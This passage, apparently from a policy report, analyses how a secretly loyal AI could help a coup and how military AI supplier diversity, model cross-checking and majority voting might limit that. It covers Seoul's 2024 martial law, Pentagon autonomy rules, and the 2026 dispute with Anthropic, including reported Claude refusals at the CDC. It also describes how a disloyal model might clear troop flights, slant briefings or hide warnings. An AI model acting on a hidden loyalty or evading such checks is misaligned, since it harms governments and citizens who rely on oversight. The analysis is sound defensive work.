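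An order to adopt AI doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it well, or at all. But the estimate of "decades" already looks wrong for software that advises commanders, since US forces used a language model in operations in early 2026. The estimate could still be right for machines that replace infantry.

### South Korea's six hours of martial law

A recent test of human refusal came on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. Because he was already in office, this was an attempted executive coup, but it relied on soldiers and happened in one night. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it, so Yoon had to prevent 151 of its 300 members from gathering to vote for that.

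- **About 10:30 p.m.** Yoon declared martial law on television. A military decree soon banned all political activity, including the Assembly's.
- **About 11:50 p.m.** The first special forces helicopters landed at the Assembly.
- **About 12:30 a.m.** Soldiers broke windows and entered the main building, where staff had built barricades out of furniture.
- **About 1 a.m.** The 190 members who had got inside voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law.
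- **About 4:30 a.m.** Yoon announced that he would lift it, and his cabinet agreed.

The Assembly voted about two and a half hours after the declaration, and martial law lasted about six hours. Prosecutors later counted roughly 1,600 soldiers and more than 3,000 police sent to the Assembly, the election commission and other sites, which should have been enough people to clear the Assembly building.

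Many of them didn't try very hard. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the door and drag the lawmakers out, which Yoon disputed. Kwak didn't do so. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he was also ordered to remove lawmakers, and that he instead told a unit on its way to the Assembly to wait at a bridge. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively.

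### What an AI in a support role could have changed

An AI probably couldn't have changed the lawmakers' behaviour. They learned of the declaration from television and their own phones, and some climbed the Assembly's walls to get in. The Speaker then called a vote under the Assembly's ordinary rules. None of this went through a system that the army or the president's office controlled.

An AI adviser also seems fairly unlikely to have changed the two commanders' decisions to refuse. It could have told Colonel Cho that armed infiltrators had seized the Assembly, but he could have watched the live broadcast and seen otherwise. He had also just declined to carry out an order from his superior, who had far more authority over him than any adviser. The soldiers inside the building could see that the people in front of them were unarmed.

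A more routine step was easier to obstruct. The special forces' helicopters needed clearance to enter the restricted airspace over central Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, an operations officer at the Capital Defense Command, held up the request three times because nobody had explained the purpose of the flight. Army headquarters eventually approved it, but the delay made the helicopters about 40 minutes late.

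If the helicopters had landed 40 minutes earlier and every other step had taken just as long, soldiers would have entered the building at about 11:50 p.m., more than an hour before the vote. Most of the lawmakers might not have arrived yet. A secretly loyal AI with permission to clear military flights could have removed this delay without persuading anyone. An honest AI might have done the same if its designers had told it to approve urgent military flights quickly.

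So a sceptic should be careful about which posts count as key. Colonel Kim was asking a routine question rather than deciding whether to join a coup. An organisation might automate routine questions like his because they slow things down.

The soldiers would still have had to drag the lawmakers out, and they showed little willingness to do so. But it would be risky to expect the same outcome everywhere. South Koreans remember military rule, and Yoon announced his plan on television before he had troops at the Assembly. A principal who had a better plan, or whose soldiers had less reason to distrust martial law, might have got further with the same number of people.

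### What American rules require of people

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the version before the 2023 revision.

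The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from a person. Under its 2023 policy, three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three officials must approve them again before they are fielded. A modified weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets or missions take it outside what officials approved. Weapons that only engage targets an operator has selected don't need this review, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks.

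The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review for urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense (2023). A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through it. Perhaps nobody had proposed one that needed it, which would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow, or perhaps officials had waived the review.

The directive's scope matters more here than its approval process. It doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons. An AI that advises a headquarters, ranks intelligence reports or clears helicopters therefore falls outside it, unless the AI is part of a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* raises a similar problem with AI agents that plan and carry out several steps for a commander, which don't fit clearly into the Pentagon's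 categories.

The June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and in late July Just Security described the update as still pending. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and keeps commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service. Accountability is also a weak deterrent to a coup, because plotters who win will probably not punish the officers who helped them.

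Congress has considered more specific rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to let people supervise them, stop them and take manual control. The bill would also require the military to record how the weapons chose their targets. These requirements would help against a secretly loyal weapon if the off switch didn't depend on the same software. Negotiators were still working on the final bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

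Rules for civilian agencies also matter, because police and federal agents would probably make the arrests in an executive coup. The Department of Homeland Security prohibits arrests and searches based solely on AI outputs. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a 2026 revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI policy, including prohibitions, if this is consistent with law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that a waiver needs no independent review, has no expiry date, and doesn't have to be disclosed to Congress.

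### Approval without judgement

A signature shows that somebody approved an action, but not that they understood it, had time to consider it or could have found out if the AI was wrong. The sceptical argument depends on informed judgement, but most rules can only enforce approval.

Suppose an officer has an hour to approve 200 targets. She has 18 seconds for each, which might be enough to notice that one is a hospital, if the map labels it correctly. She doesn't have time to check whether the AI has left out evidence against striking a target. An investigator would still find her formal approval for all 200 strikes.

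Crises make this worse. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado over the border between Iraq and Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire, accepted the classification.

Experiments also suggest that people defer to AI too readily, though not always. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, ran two experiments with 558 participants in total. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. After their first answer, a robot gave its opinion and they could change their answer. The robot's advice was random, but when it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer most of the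 time. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers only about 50%.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. So an army that gives every officer a short introduction to AI might make over-reliance worse.

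These results support the claim that a secretly loyal AI could corrupt targeting or threat warnings. They are much weaker evidence about a coup, partly because the participants were members of the public rather than serving officers. The tasks were also hard to do unaided, and nobody in either experiment had strong prior beliefs about the answer. A colonel has strong beliefs about arresting the legislature, but he might not question a request that looks routine, such as moving a unit to another base the day before the arrests.

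The sceptical argument also works better against some plots than others. Refusal stops a principal who needs people to act for him, but it does little against a general who only needs other officers to stay out of the way. An AI that gives those officers a reason to wait for clarification doesn't have to overcome their reluctance to break the law, because waiting is usually legal and feels cautious.

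Making approval more informed takes staff. The Pentagon's 2026 rules for software teams treat AI-generated code as unverified and require a person to review changes that affect security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It is less clear how well the department monitors AI projects once they are in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review of 10 of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials on three of the 10 projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The group that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorised posts.

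### When the sceptical argument would stop holding

The argument depends on how many people a principal needs. Suppose that each person needed for a coup has an independent 5% chance of refusing, and that any refusal stops it. The chance that at least one person refuses is 99% if the coup needs 100 people, 40% if it needs 10, and 14% if it needs three. Real soldiers influence one another, and several refusals in Seoul only slowed the attempt, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But a principal who needs only three people can also choose them carefully, which makes a refusal even less likely.

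The sceptical argument would therefore fail once a force big enough to seize and hold the seat of government could move and fire without the informed cooperation of anyone outside the plot. In staffing terms, this happens when so few people operate the force that the principal can pick, deceive or replace all of them. In terms of permissions, it happens when AI can pass on an order and machines can carry it out before anyone who understands the order can stop it. Automating only the targeting or only the paperwork wouldn't be enough if soldiers still had to enter the building.

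An army might remove human approval from its attacks without buying any new machines. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Anduril also describes teams of autonomous systems under one human operator. If a commander dropped the requirement for the operator's approval, the same drones would need far less human cooperation.

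As of July 2026, no public report showed that the US military had authorised offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but the military plans to move in that direction. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The Pentagon wants it in place by 1 October 2027 (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). Officials had set nearer deadlines by December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army also wants to speed up fielding autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*).

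These weapons are meant for foreign wars, and some of the plans pair machines with human crews. A unit of 50 robots that needs 40 soldiers to fuel, load and direct it leaves plenty of people who could refuse. If the same unit needs just two operators at a distant base, who see only what the software shows them, refusal is a much weaker safeguard, especially when the unit is stationed near the capital.

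## Which companies' models the US military and government relied on, 2024 to 2026

How many people a principal still needs depends partly on which AI models are already used in military headquarters and government offices, and on who trained them. Outsiders know more about this for the United States than they otherwise would, because the Pentagon had a dispute with one of its suppliers in 2026 and the lawsuits made dates, emails and contract terms public. The public record is fairly good on which companies had contracts but includes very little about what their models could do without a person's approval.

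### The first suppliers

Military use of frontier models seems to have started with Claude. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to put such models on classified government networks. Anthropic had an interest in claiming to be first, but the year looks right, because a federal appeals court later wrote that the Department of Defense began using Claude for various military operations in 2024. The court's order appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

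From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national-security customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Staff used it through other companies' platforms, including Maven, which the defence technology company Palantir operates. The government gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 it cleared Claude for sensitive unclassified work.

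By July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The four contracts could total $800 million, but the department may have paid much less.

Civilian agencies have their own purchasing deals. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, announced an agreement with Anthropic to deliver Claude Gov to executive agencies, Congress and the courts. The agreement doesn't show how many agencies then used the model. One civilian deployment, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is on record because Claude refused some of the agency's prompts in 2025. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic and its partners eventually fixed the problem. The government later used the refusals as evidence against Anthropic in court.

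The deployment with the most users began in December 2025, when the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini was the first model on it. Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow.

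More than 1.3 million people had used the portal by the start of May 2026, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements* from the War Department (a name the Department of Defense now also uses). By 2 July, the number had grown to almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

But most of that use was probably light. The department counted "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months. If that means 50 million, the average user had sent about 38 prompts, or fewer than two a week. Many people joined partway through, so the regular users must have sent more. Some of the work was still fairly sensitive. Officials were using AI to produce the reports that Congress relies on to oversee them, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). A secretly loyal model with that job couldn't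 move any troops, but it could influence what legislators learn about the military.

At the end of 2025, Gemini probably had far more users at the Pentagon than Claude, but Claude was much closer to decisions about the use of force. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research and technology, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He presumably meant the classified systems, since Gemini was already running on the portal. If he was right, the department relied on one company's model for all frontier-AI work in the part of its operations that a coup plotter would care about most.

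### The dispute over Anthropic's terms

The dispute began when the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. Anthropic's terms already let military customers use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

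Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to Michael that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department thought the law should set the limits, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto military decisions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

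Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. It's hard to see how he could justify both threats, since Claude would have to be both too risky for the department to use and essential to it.

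Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day and gave the department six months to phase out Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic in stages, so news reports disagree about whether it did so in February or March. Hegseth announced the decision on 27 February and made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by 2 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

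Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It didn't want judges managing how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

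The final rulings split the same way. On 27 August Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the rulings differ because the law in the California case requires a bad motive on the supplier's part, whereas the D.C. Circuit majority decided that the other law doesn't. The dissenting judge thought it did. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling against the broader restrictions still stands.

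### What the courts made of a supplier's power over its model

The government argued that a supplier might corrupt its own model, though neither case was about secret loyalty. It first claimed that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after the department had installed it, but later dropped this claim because Anthropic had no such access. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit still accepted that the software was "subject to manipulation", because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

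A principal inside an AI company would rely on the same control over training and updates. But every other supplier has that control too, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, though the D.C. Circuit didn't require one.

The Pentagon said it feared that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and that people might die as a result. Its evidence was the CDC's trouble in 2025 and a claim that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Amodei says the company never objected to particular operations. The Pentagon removed a supplier that had stated its limits openly, but it could not have used the same evidence to find one whose model had a hidden purpose.

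According to Lin's order, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its terms on military users and couldn't directly see what they did with Claude. The software recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores. If Claude had behaved suspiciously on a classified network, only the government and its contractors could have noticed.

### From one classified supplier to several

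On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle on its classified networks. Some reports count seven companies because Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). Officials didn't disclose the contracts' value, when deployment would begin, or which models would be deployed first, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026).

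The eight agreements covered fewer than eight independent frontier models. Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, had models of their own already in wide use. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were included largely because they run data centres. NVIDIA mainly sells chips, and Reflection is a start-up that NVIDIA backs. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already won contracts in July 2025, so the agreements gave the Pentagon new options on classified networks more than new developers.

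The Pentagon took months to turn the options into working systems. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 31 August it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, where Gemini had been the only model for about eight months. The portal handles sensitive but unclassified data, so the additions did not replace Claude on classified systems. Three million people have access to the new models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (2026), though far fewer may use them.

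On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved away from Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said that Palantir had moved all the Maven work "months ago". On 5 October a defence official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

People who had worked with the department's AI gave the BBC a different account, according to MyJoyOnline's copy of the BBC's report, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They said that a week earlier staff were still using Claude for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, and that it was still part of Maven. Both accounts might be partly right if Palantir had switched most users while some offices kept an older connection. Otherwise, one of them is wrong about which model the department was using in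 the war.

The official position also became a little less definite. On 20 November, a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied "Not for sort of war activities" and also ruled out supply-chain work and anything else Anthropic's terms forbid, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer leaves open the possibility of some other use. In May he had described Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and fixing security flaws, as a separate matter that the whole government was handling.

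Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A win for Anthropic would remove the label, but it wouldn't oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again. Nobody in the California case disputed that the department could choose its own suppliers.

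### What it took to remove Claude

The statement of 5 October came 213 days after the order of 6 March, about a month more than the order allowed. The department had strong reason to hurry, because its most senior officials had publicly called Claude a danger to national security.

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude was so deeply integrated into Maven that removing it quickly would have been difficult. She said these systems "are not just plug and play". A former senior defence official also recalled concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools.

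The department's behaviour suggests that it depended on Claude. It barred contractors from using Anthropic but required the company to keep supplying the model for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Just after the designation, it was still negotiating with Anthropic and told the company that "we are very close here". One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees kept using Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the controversy.

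The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude without interrupting the work it did during a war. It could presumably have switched Claude off much faster if commanders had been willing to lose that work. If an investigator found strong evidence of a secret loyalty during a crisis, commanders would have to choose between a model they no longer trusted and no model at all, and some would probably keep using the model until they had proof.

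The department may have depended on Claude less for its quality than because connecting any model to military data takes time. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He had an interest in making the change sound successful, but if he was even roughly right, other models could do the job once engineers had connected them. The department replaced the model inside Maven but kept Maven, so it still depends on Palantir for the platform.

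Taking Claude off a network also leaves its earlier work in place. According to Lin's order, defence contractors supply products that include Claude or that they made with Anthropic's technology. Any deliberate flaws Claude had written into a contractor's code would remain after the department changed suppliers.

### Is the Pentagon avoiding lock-in?

The Pentagon presents the 2026 agreements as protection against dependence on one company. In May it promised to build an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", and an official repeated the phrase when ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal. Michael said that the best model changes every month or so, and that soldiers would suffer if their only supplier fell behind. That is a reason to use several suppliers even if all of them are honest, and none of the officials mentioned hidden loyalties as a reason.

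The department has made real progress in diversifying its models. Its classified systems went from apparently one frontier model to at least two, from OpenAI and xAI, and GenAI.mil went from one to three. Replacing a model should also be easier now that the department has done it once and has contracts and some experience.

In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department wasn't telling Congress or the public how it used these tools (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether several suppliers share a function or each supplier has its own. Kahn's point about integration is also a problem, because a contract with a second supplier is little help in an emergency if connecting its model takes months.

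Harris and Cho describe a concern that the government's actions could discourage innovation and competition, and report that contractors have become more cautious. The department also requires every AI supplier to accept "any lawful use", so a company that won't let its model operate lethal weapons autonomously can't be a supplier, however good its model is. The rule probably makes the remaining suppliers' contracts more alike, but not necessarily their models.

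### Suppliers by function

The table shows the situation in late 2026 and, where it matters, the earlier companies. "Not public" means the information isn't in official statements or the press reports named here.

| Function | Supplier of the model | Network | Users | Permissions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Google from December 2025; OpenAI and xAI as well from 31 August 2026 | GenAI.mil, for sensitive unclassified data | Almost 1.7 million had used it by July 2026; 3 million have access; split between models not public | Chat, files and custom assistants; accounts of agents conflict | Vincent; Kelley; Quiroz-Gutierrez |
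| Command support | Anthropic at first; then OpenAI and xAI, inside Palantir's Maven | Classified | Number using the language models not public | Help to identify possible targets; anything the models may send or start by themselves not public | Vincent; MyJoyOnline |
| Intelligence analysis | Anthropic until about October 2026; OpenAI in some military departments; full list not public | Classified, partly through Maven | Not public | Sort large amounts of data and help write briefs for senior officials; other permissions not public | MyJoyOnline; Harris and Cho |
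| Cyber operations | Anthropic, reportedly; current suppliers not public | Not public | Not public | Anthropic's terms allowed offensive operations; technical permissions not public | Harris and Cho; U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |

The table has the most detail about office work, which is probably the least useful function for taking over a state. Its gaps don't suggest that the military is hiding anything improper, since it has good reasons to keep its targeting software secret. But because of these gaps, a public list of suppliers can't rule out that one company's model does all the work in a sensitive function.

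Even for office work, it isn't clear what the models can do. The Pentagon said in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil. In September, an official with access to the portal complained to DefenseScoop that he couldn't build agents, connect the portal to other software or give it access to his inbox. The Pentagon and the official may mean different things by "agent". The Pentagon could be counting saved instructions for filling in travel forms, while the official wanted something that could act on his email. If so, the portal's models mostly write text for people to use, and a secretly loyal one would have very limited permissions there.

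It can be hard to tell which company's model a military cyber tool uses. A task force and soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The officer in charge said his team builds such tools on GenAI.mil, Maven and a third platform, but the article doesn't name the model inside this one. The unit's commander might know which team built the tool but not which company trained its model.

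### What a concentration index can hide

Economists often measure vendor concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares. Suppose that three companies' models have 70%, 20% and 10% of a department's users. The index is:

0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

The index is 1 when one company supplies every user, 0.33 when three companies have equal shares, and 0.1 when ten do. Squaring the shares gives large ones more weight, so the company with 70% contributes nine tenths of the total here. If each user in a large department uses one model, the index is the chance that two users picked at random use the same company's model, which here is 0.54.

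Like a plain count of users, though, the index gives a clerk the same weight as the officer who drafts a command's orders. Suppose 100,000 people in a department use AI. Of these, 99,000 do office work and are split evenly among five companies, 19,800 each. The other 1,000 work in command support, and all use company A. Across the whole department, A has 20.8% of users and each of the other four has 19.8%, so the index is 0.2001, barely above the minimum of 0.2 for five suppliers. Within command support, where A is the only supplier, the index is 1.

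Measuring by money instead of users wouldn't necessarily help. If all 100,000 licences cost the same, the index for spending is also 0.2001. If command support costs more per user, company A's share goes up, but the total still won't show what the extra money bought.

For example, the Pentagon's four contracts of July 2025 had the same ceiling, so each company had a 25% share and the index was 0.25, the lowest possible with four suppliers. But if Michael's description is correct, the department was relying on one model for its classified work at the time, so the index for that work was 1. If each of the eight companies of May 2026 is given an equal share, the index falls to 0.125, even though most of the replacements for Claude were not yet running.

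A more useful index would cover one function at a time and measure each model's share of the work, such as its share of a headquarters' draft orders or of the intelligence reports that reach a minister. It would also need a separate figure for platforms. If Maven divided its work equally among models from three companies, the index for models would be 0.33. All three would still receive data and return answers through Palantir's software, so the index for platforms would be 1.

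## Whether several suppliers limit what one loyalty can reach

By late 2026 the Pentagon was using models from several companies, mainly so that its staff wouldn't be stuck with one that had fallen behind. This might also protect it against secret loyalties, since a loyalty can only do harm where somebody uses the model that has it. The amount of protection depends on how many functions a principal needs and on how separate the differently named models really are.

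### The case for several suppliers

Forethought recommends a "balance of production", in which an army buys its autonomous weapons from several manufacturers so that no single manufacturer could win a coup by subverting its own machines. Forethought adds that this isn't enough if all the manufacturers use one developer's AI to design or pilot their machines. A drone maker and a tank maker can have different owners, factories and staff and still sell weapons with the same secret loyalty. Forethought therefore wants several developers to supply the AI as well.

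Banerjee gives a reason to expect that using several suppliers would limit what one secret loyalty can reach. A secret loyalty exists only if a person or group instilled it, and he thinks the same person or group is unlikely to do that at every leading company at once. If Anthropic's model were loyal to somebody, OpenAI's model probably wouldn't be loyal to the same person. Misalignment may be different, because if aligning AI is very hard, every developer could fail for the same reason.

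Banerjee concludes that models from different companies could check one another. A government that suspected one company's model could give Claude, Gemini and GPT the same problem and have each verify the others' work. If one had a hidden loyalty, the other two should notice the discrepancies. He thinks this is worth doing but not a complete solution.

### An example with four functions

Suppose a state uses AI for command support, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and government communications, and each model family has a 5% chance of being compromised by a secret loyalty. If one family performs all four functions, there is a 5% chance that all four are compromised. If four independent families perform one function each, that chance falls to 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. But the chance that at least one function is compromised rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%.

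The average number of compromised functions is 0.2 in both cases, but using four families makes it much less likely that several functions are compromised at once.

| Compromised functions the principal needs | Chance with one family everywhere | Chance with four independent families |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four | 5% | 18.5% |
| Any two | 5% | 1.4% |
| Any three | 5% | 0.048% |
| All four | 5% | 0.000625% |

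So diversity helps if a seizure needs two or more functions, and hurts if any one of them would be enough. If only one particular function matters, diversity among the others makes no difference. For example, if command support would be enough and the other three functions wouldn't, the risk is 5% however many companies supply those three.

An AI running only intelligence, cyber or communications functions looks unable to seize power, but one running all three looks much more dangerous, which is a good reason to give them different suppliers. The case for several suppliers is weaker for an army of autonomous weapons, because a fraction of the machines might be enough to seize power. If a quarter would do, splitting the army equally between four suppliers would give a principal four chances to get that quarter, unless the rest of the army would fight back.

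The table also treats every loyalty as serving the same principal. Two compromised functions are of little use to a principal if one of them serves somebody else. If each loyalty belonged to one of 25 equally likely principals (Banerjee's count of the high-priority suspects), the chance that two or more of the four functions served the same principal would be about 0.06%, not 1.4%. Real principals aren't equally likely, though, and an intelligence service that can get into one company can probably get into others.

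Models with rival loyalties could still do damage. A foreign government that controlled the cyber model and an executive who controlled the command-support model might obstruct each other, or they might both gain from a weaker domestic government. Each would have some reason to expose the other, but exposing one loyalty would probably lead officials to examine every model, so both might prefer to keep quiet.

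The independence assumption matters far more than the 5% figure. If there were a 1% chance that one spy agency had compromised all four families, the chance of losing all four functions would be at least 1%, which is 1,600 times the figure in the table. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the example can't show how safe any government is.

### Three ways to use several models

A government can give each function its own supplier, as in the example, to keep one loyalty from covering several functions. This is especially useful where people in one function check the work of another, as when a minister phones a general about a doubtful briefing. But each function still depends on one model, and if investigators found a loyalty in it, the government might have no replacement ready. Six months after the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude, about a tenth of the classified work still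 hadn't moved to other models, according to an official quoted by Vincent.

A second arrangement lets people choose between several models within one function, as they can on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. This makes it easier to drop a supplier, but it limits a loyalty's reach only if users spread out across the models. Suppose eight commanders have troops near the capital, and a false report of a successful coup will become true if five of them believe it. If no more than three commanders use any one model, a single disloyal model can't mislead enough of them. If all eight use the same disloyal model, it could mislead all of them, even though others were available.

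Having several suppliers also makes secrets harder to keep, because several models may see the same sensitive data. With three independent model families, the chance that at least one is compromised is 14.3%. Even a disloyal model with few users might learn something its principal wants to know.

The third arrangement requires independent models to agree before an action goes ahead. If two models must both approve each military flight into restricted airspace over a capital, for example, one disloyal model can't clear a flight alone. If each model independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 0.25%. But either model can now block a flight, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 9.75%. Blocking could be enough for a principal if the flights are carrying troops to defend the parliament.

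A majority vote among three models deals with both problems, because one disloyal model can't force or prevent an action. The chance that at least two are compromised is 0.7%. The government has to pay for three models, wait for the slowest, and investigate when one disagrees. It also has to trust the software that counts the votes. Forethought suggests giving autonomous weapons a hard-coded off switch that doesn't depend on a neural network. A vote counter could be similarly simple, so that people could read all of its code.

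Voting among models works much better for yes-or-no decisions than for briefings. Even two honest models will write different briefings, so a reader can't tell from the differences alone that one is slanted.

Requiring a majority is also the wrong rule for warnings. Suppose three models each sift the same 10,000 intelligence reports and pick 200. If analysts read only the reports that at least two models picked, two models can keep a report from them even if the third picked it. If analysts read every report that any model picked, a disloyal model can't hide a plot by leaving reports out, as long as one of the others picks them. But analysts may then have to read 600 reports instead of 200.

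### Different names, same dependencies

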